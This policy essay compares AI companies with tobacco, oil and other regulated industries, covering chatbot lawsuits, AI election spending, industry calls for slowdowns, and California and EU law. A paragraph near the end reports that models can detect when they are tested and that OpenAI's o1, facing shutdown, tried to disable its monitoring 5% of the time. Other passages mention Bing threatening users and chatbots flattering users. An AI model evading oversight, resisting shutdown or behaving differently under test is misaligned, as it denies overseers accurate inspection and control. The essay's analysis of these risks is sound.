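In the best-known case against OpenAI, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in 2025, say that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denies that it caused his death, and says that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke the company's terms of use. A 12-year-old victim of the Tumbler Ridge shooting has also sued the company. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation after a gunman at Florida State University consulted ChatGPT. According to The Capitol Forum's interview, 42 attorneys general have sent AI companies a joint letter asking for changes and data.

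Meyer thinks prosecutors should copy the case against Philip Morris. They would have to show that executives knew of a danger, knew it was tied to the product's profits, and hid it from the people at risk, but they would not need to explain how the product works internally. The strategy fits chatbot flattery well, since a chatbot that agrees with its users may keep them talking longer. Concealment would be harder to prove against companies that publish so many of their own failures.

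The closest recent precedent is social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed apps that harmed a young woman who had used them since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, including $4.2 million from Meta. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal.

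Meta's revenue is roughly $200 billion a year, so it takes in $4.2 million in about eleven minutes. One verdict of that size will not change its behaviour. But thousands of similar claims are pending, and 3,000 awards of $6 million would come to $18 billion. The plaintiffs got around Section 230's protection for websites by suing over how the companies designed their apps. AI developers probably have less protection from that law, because their chatbots write the words themselves.

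These cases moved faster than the lawsuits against DuPont. A former Facebook employee leaked research on teenagers' mental health in 2021, and the verdicts came less than five years later. The cases are still a poor guide to the largest risks of AI. A family can identify the chatbot a child used and produce the conversations, but after a cyberattack or a disease outbreak, victims might never learn which model helped the attacker, if any did.

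### Money in the 2026 elections

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying the US government in 2025, up from $1.8 million and $0.7 million respectively in 2024. Meta spent about $26 million, though much of that was unrelated to AI. Groups linked to the AI industry spent much more on elections, putting $79 million into 68 congressional races in the 2026 cycle (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

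Two networks supplied the money, and they want different laws:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light rules, and a national law that overrides the states | Stronger safeguards |
| Donors include | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Dario Amodei ($1 million), and Anthropic through a related nonprofit |
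| Race for New York's 12th District | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that it not use the money for elections. The condition is weaker than it sounds, because a gift that pays a political group's rent frees other money for advertising.

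Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on his primary, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After the primaries, the networks grew more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest sum on a competitive race, to support a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

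Such money could still do harm. Sledge describes the networks as copies of a cryptocurrency group that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish its critics. A legislator who watches a colleague lose after an $8 million campaign may decide not to write an AI bill, and that effect would not appear in election results. The number of AI bills that Democrats plan for 2027 suggests that few legislators have been deterred so far.

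The cigarette companies took a common position in Washington. In New York, by contrast, the side that wanted stronger AI rules spent almost twice as much as the side that wanted light ones. Lawmakers can therefore hear competing technical advice, although both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome.

### Executives who ask for rules

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Mills adds that Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development.

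In November, Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require developers to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture. Some people who want strict rules are suspicious too. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) calls Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reports that other critics worry about innovation and competition with China.

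The charge of self-interest is plausible for some parts of the plan. Compulsory tests burden small companies more than large ones, and a rule that slowed every developer equally would preserve today's ranking, which benefits the leaders. The 60-day wait is harder to explain this way, since it would first bind the company whose models already do the most research. The same is true of a power to block training. Amodei is asking for regulators who can stop Anthropic, whereas the cigarette companies in 1965 wanted a federal law that kept regulators from acting.

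A company risks little, however, by asking for regulation that a president has promised to refuse. Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive called for a slowdown. That may be hypocrisy, or Anthropic may be caught in the kind of race that the economic models describe, and its conduct so far fits both explanations. We could tell which is right if Congress came close to passing a strict law, because a company that wanted one would lobby for it then, while a company that didn't would start asking for amendments.

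Six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company over the September statements. They allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an agreement among competitors to give customers less, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

If the companies had secretly agreed to delay their models, good intentions would probably not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. But American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, and several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of a secret deal. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so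 that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. A slowdown ordered by Congress would avoid the antitrust problem.

### What the new laws have produced

California's law has been in force for less than a year. Its most visible effect is that the large developers have published safety frameworks, which most had already written. The state's emergency office receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models that companies use only internally. The risk summaries are important, given what employees told Axios, but both kinds of document are confidential, and the office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until January 2027.

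In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Under the California law, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty, so the promises that companies write for themselves now have some legal force. The law also gives companies a new reason to write vaguely, because only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the attorney general can't enforce a promise that the company can interpret however it likes.

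The EU's rules require more, but much of what developers send to the European Commission is confidential too. The Commission's power to fine these developers is only a few months old, and its investigations are slow. The Commission took two years to fine the social network X €120 million under an older law on online platforms.

Governments have sometimes acted faster under older laws. Around New Year 2026, users made sexualised pictures of real women and of children with xAI's chatbot Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop, and the European Commission opened an investigation under the EU's platform law. By mid-January xAI had restricted the feature. Governments did not need to understand the model, because everyone could see the pictures and most countries already had laws against at least some of them. It will rarely be this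 easy for governments to act on problems that only a model's developer can examine.

### Four years is a short time

The old corporate records came mostly from lawsuits, so they over-represent companies that behaved badly. The AI record is skewed differently, because it consists largely of what companies chose to publish and what their employees leaked. METR could criticise Anthropic in detail because Anthropic gave it access, and no outsider has published a comparable account of xAI or Meta. A reader who only counted criticisms would therefore rank the more open company as the worse one.

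Anthropic had no public shareholders until November 2026, so its earlier conduct is weak evidence of how it will behave when delaying a model could lower its share price. There are only about five frontier developers, too few for a statistical comparison like the one Akey and Appel made across thousands of factories. Some harms would also not have appeared yet, such as the effects on adults of confiding in chatbots since age ten.

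Good public behaviour is especially hard to interpret this early. In 1958, four years after the Frank Statement, the cigarette companies were paying for research at respected universities and had a board of independent scientists to choose the projects. An observer who knew only that would have thought the industry was taking the problem seriously. Internal papers showing otherwise did not come out for another 36 years.

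## How far the comparison with earlier technologies carries

Almost any AI policy has a precedent. People who want strict rules cite tobacco, and people who want light ones cite the internet. Gruver (2026) cites the stock market in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*. In the 1930s President Franklin Roosevelt refused to nationalise the banks and let the securities industry police itself under a government agency. American capital markets then flourished while Europe's struggled, so Gruver wants Congress to take the same approach to AI.

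Gruver could be right, but one case isn't enough to show it, because American markets differ from European ones in many ways besides who polices the brokers. He also expects customers to avoid any AI company outside the new body, as investors avoid brokers outside the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. But federal law requires nearly all brokers to join that authority, and Bernard Madoff's firm was a member throughout the last years of his multibillion-dollar fraud.

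### What a comparison has to show

A past case is good evidence for an AI policy when the same mechanism operates in AI development. DuPont could keep polluting because outsiders knew only what DuPont told them about PFOA. An AI company has the same advantage if only it can test its unreleased models, whether or not its executives resemble DuPont's.

Somebody must also have faced a choice that could have changed what followed. DuPont did in 1984, when it decided to keep its tap-water results secret. A decision that year not to publish one more paper on global warming would not count, because the paper would not have changed what followed.

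Finally, historians shouldn't choose cases by how they ended. Suppose engineers had warned their managers before eight out of ten industrial disasters, and also at 72 of 90 similar companies where nothing went wrong. The rate is 80% in both groups, so a warning doesn't help anyone predict a disaster. A historian who studied only the disasters would seem to have found a strong lesson about ignored warnings.

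### California's six cases

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. He asked a group of scholars for advice on what to do instead, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* the following June. The group looked for "critical junctures" at which regulation could have changed the outcome, which is a good method.

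The first case is the internet, which was designed for a small community of people who trusted each other. By 1976, researchers were warning that most operating systems were very hard to secure. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that was meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself uncontrollably and infected 5% to 10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and they became much harder to fix once businesses depended on the network.

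The group concludes that governments should build in safety early. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND Corporation study, suggests the early internet may be a best case, in which the government paid for research and then left the private sector to innovate. He points out that a technology's dangers are hard to see while it is new and easy to change, and that by the time people can see them, it is hard to change. He declines to say whether more government control would have been better. Thierer thinks less control made the internet succeed. All three are guessing about how a different internet would have turned out, so we can't conclude much from the case.

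The tobacco and oil cases are stronger because their mechanism is well documented: companies knew about risks and cast doubt on them in public. Some people who commented on a draft objected that AI companies are much more open than tobacco companies were. The group says it isn't accusing AI companies of having the same motives. That disclaimer costs its argument little, because even an honest company may keep quiet about a risk that it considers unproven. (The group does misread the study by Supran and colleagues when it describes Exxon's climate models as 63% to 83% accurate.)

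The group then adds pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as successes. This makes the selection less lopsided, but the group still chose each case because of how it turned out, and it barely discusses drawbacks. It praises building codes without mentioning that critics blame some of them for expensive housing. One example is the rule that most American apartment buildings above three storeys need two staircases. Seat belts are the best of the three examples. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. Cars with belts still did everything they had done before, whereas a rule that holds back an AI model for testing makes customers wait.

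The report soon influenced California law, though more on disclosure than on verification. SB 53, which became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, began in early 2025 as a bill to protect whistleblowers and build a public computing cluster. In July, Senator Scott Wiener drew on the group's recommendations to add safety frameworks and incident reports. His July version also required outside audits from 2030, in line with the group's conclusion from tobacco and oil that somebody independent should check what companies disclose. Legislators removed the audits before the final vote, and Newsom signed the bill in September.

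### RAND's four technologies

Vermeer chose his cases because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and because they differ from each other. This is better than choosing by outcome, and the outcomes were mixed:

| Technology | Cost of entry | Physical things to control | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | Uranium, plutonium, tests, missiles | President Kennedy feared up to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s; only ten states have ever had the bomb |
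| Internet | Falling | Cables and computers | It grew quickly under private standards bodies |
| Encryption | Low | Almost none | American export controls largely collapsed around 2000 |
| Genetic engineering | Low | Cell cultures, patients | Scientists kept to a voluntary pause in the 1970s, but one created gene-edited babies in 2018 |

One of Vermeer's lessons is that governments control physical objects much better than information. For years the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Determined foreigners got it anyway, American software companies lost sales, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that engineers were still finding decades later. He therefore warns against policies that depend on stopping the spread of software or model weights.

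Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which a government can track somewhat as it tracks uranium. A finished model is more like encryption, so the same system can move from the first row of the table to the third when somebody posts its weights online.

Vermeer's other main lesson is that rules last when the people involved agree about the danger. Scientists voluntarily stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories everywhere respected the pause. In 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California to decide how researchers could safely resume the experiments. Vermeer contrasts that pause with the one in AI development that a 2023 open letter called for, which even many of the letter's signatories ignored. He doubts that any pause will work until people agree on the risks.

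Money is another possible explanation. Hardly anyone was earning much from gene splicing in 1975, and Genentech, the first company to build a large business on it, opened the next year. The scientists may have agreed easily because they had little money to lose. If so, AI companies could agree completely about the danger and still not pause.

The nuclear comparison has a similar problem, because officials who wanted fewer nuclear weapons did not have to overrule shareholders. *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026), a briefing book from the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, points out that nuclear weapons and the internet both began inside government, while private companies are central to AI.

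### Tobacco money and technology money

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares how tobacco and technology companies have paid for academic research. Among the research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, it identifies 33 who had published on the ethics of AI and whose funding could be traced. Of these, 58% had received money directly from a large technology company, and 97% had some financial tie, which could be a student fellowship or an old internship.

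The first figure is less striking when compared with the 52% for all computer science professors with known funding. In a group of 33, the difference is about two professors. The 97% leaves out another 16 ethics researchers whose funding was unknown. If none of them had ties, the true figure would be 65%.

A bigger weakness is that a list of payments doesn't show whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero checked this for tobacco in 1998 by examining 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. Among authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that the smoke was not harmful, compared with 13% of other authors. A similar count for AI would be far better evidence than a list of grants.

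Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that technology companies intend to corrupt research. They admit to bringing up tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because colleagues had been too quick to dismiss the problem. This may persuade readers, but disgusted readers are less likely to notice where the comparison fails. Abdalla and Abdalla themselves concede that it fails in one respect, because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

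### Which way each difference cuts

The FDA approves a drug for a particular illness, but a general-purpose AI model can write poems, screen tenants and help design proteins, and nobody can test it for every use. This difference counts against licensing whole models like drugs. It favours letting existing agencies regulate particular uses, with special rules for developers only for dangers that a model poses wherever it is used, such as helping people make weapons.

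AI also changes faster than most earlier technologies. Nine years passed between Volvo's introduction of its seat belt and the American requirement, and nine years ago no chatbot could write a useful computer program. People disagree about how much faster AI will change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will behave much like other powerful technologies, and that governments should focus on reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient to failures. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that within two to ten years AI will start to improve itself in a loop. History would then be a poor guide, because human engineers set the pace in every earlier case. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of help from AI. This supports the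 first step of that prediction, although the speed-up could level off. Under either view, lawmakers should make rules easy to update.

The small number of frontier developers makes them easier to supervise. King and Lenox's chemical data covered about 1,500 companies, while an AI inspector would have about five to visit. But an agency that oversees so few companies will probably hire from them and rely on them for information, so the companies could also capture it more easily.

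Because model weights can be copied, whether a developer can recall a model depends on how it was released. If customers can use the model only through the developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it from everyone the same day, which is easier than recalling a car or drug. If anyone can download the weights, a recall is impossible. Checks before release therefore matter more for downloadable models, and protection against theft matters for all models.

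Governments that required seat belts in cars did not worry that the rule would help a rival win a war, but many American officials do worry about losing to China in AI. That worry is a good reason to oppose a rule that would greatly slow only American developers, but a weak reason to oppose incident reports, which barely slow anyone. Rivals can also make agreements. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, partly because each side could detect the other's explosions. A training run is harder to detect, so a similar agreement on AI would need another way to catch cheating.

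Cigarette companies denied that their product was dangerous, while the heads of AI companies often say that theirs might be. So concealment is less of a problem so far, but open warnings may not be enough, as they weren't with leaded gasoline. The scientists at Asilomar had stopped work when they warned about the danger, but AI developers have mostly carried on. Their warnings could still matter in court, because a company that has told investors about catastrophic risks can't easily say later that nobody could have foreseen them.

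A boiler works the same way during an inspection as at any other time. Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less during emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to recognise the tests. The California group reports that AI models can often detect when they are being tested, though nobody designed them to. In one set of tests, OpenAI's o1 model was given information suggesting that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal, and it tried to disable the system monitoring it 5% of the time. Models' ability to detect tests weakens inspection, which has one of the best records of any safety measure, and makes it more important to monitor models in use. Developers aren't excused because they didn't intend what a model does, just as Morris was convicted even though he never meant to damage any computers.

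History is a weaker guide if AI could cause a disaster that society can't recover from. Congress could fix its steamboat law because boilers kept bursting, and American utilities improved their reactors after the Three Mile Island accident, which killed nobody at the time. Civilisation has survived every technology in the record, so the record would look reassuring until such a disaster happened, and afterwards nobody would be able to learn from it. Estimates of the danger therefore have to come from tests, near misses and reasoning about how the systems work.

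### Waiting for evidence

Such a danger raises the question of how much proof a government needs before it acts. Five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policies should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a law aimed at a poorly understood risk may do more harm than good. They asked researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. According to Transformer's *What would evidence based AI policy*, the subtext of many calls for evidence-based policy at the time was that catastrophic risks should be left alone until we learn more.

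In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies decide what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Harms that are easy to measure also get more attention than subtle ones, and a system can work well right up to a disaster.

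The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Counting the other shuttles, NASA had flown 24 missions without losing one. That record was weak evidence of safety, because even if each flight had a 12% chance of disaster, 24 in a row would still succeed about one time in twenty. A few years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence for the same reason.

Casper and colleagues also observe that tobacco and oil companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and they invite readers to guess which of several quotations came from those debates and which from the debate about AI. The quotations sound alike, but an honest scientist with real doubts would use the same words, so the exercise can't show who is wrong. They also object that *A Path* did not disclose the business ties of five of its seventeen authors. That complaint is fair, but it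 doesn't refute the paper's argument.

The paper's best point is its distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, such as releasing a certain model. Process rules govern how it works, for example by making it register models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they help produce that evidence. Of the 15 process measures the paper lists, it counts nine as fully adopted by the European Union as of February 2025, three by China and one by the United States.

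Registering an AI model is probably a negligible burden if the form is short, but process rules can become burdensome. A 1970 law requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The law doesn't forbid any project, yet between 2010 and 2018 a full study took four and a half years on average, partly because opponents can sue if they think a study is incomplete. Process rules for AI will stay light only if a mistake in the paperwork can't block a release.

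The two sides are closer than they sound. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more transparency, monitoring and incident reports, and several of them went on to write the California report, which cites Casper and colleagues in recommending policies that generate evidence. They still disagree about restricting a model before it has hurt anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that such restrictions need a stronger justification, especially where society could protect itself in less restrictive ways. Better computer security, for instance, would help against human hackers as well as AI.

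That is a sensible standard for a permanent ban, but it is too strict for a short delay, which a government can end as soon as tests find no problem. The standard also can't require a record of past harm, because a disaster that happens only once leaves no earlier cases to study. Marginal risk is also a weak test if each model is always compared with the latest rival. If ten successive models are each 10% more dangerous than the one before, every release looks acceptable, but the tenth model is 2.6 times as dangerous as the one that preceded the first.

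### Shared mechanisms and mere resemblance

The most reliable lessons depend on facts that are already true of AI companies. These companies know more about their models than regulators do, they might be unable to pay for a disaster, their directors depend on managers for information, and competition discourages caution. Outside testers who need a developer's permission to publish have a reason to be lenient, as steamboat inspectors did when the owners paid them. These lessons apply even if AI is less deadly than asbestos and its executives are more honest than those who sold cigarettes.

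Other lessons rest on resemblance alone. The fact that tobacco executives lied about cancer doesn't make it likely that AI executives are lying about their test results. Seat belts were cheap, but testing a frontier model may not be. The internet grew quickly under light rules, but in its early years it did not carry the same risks as AI. An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites might be able to count chips, but it could not count copies of a model on private computers.

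We don't yet know whether some comparisons hold. Lead from gasoline harmed children for decades before scientists could measure the damage well. Chatbots might be doing something similar to children who confide in them every day, or they might be doing no harm. We can't learn which from the history of lead, but it is a good reason to start collecting data now, while some children still don't use chatbots and can serve as a comparison group.
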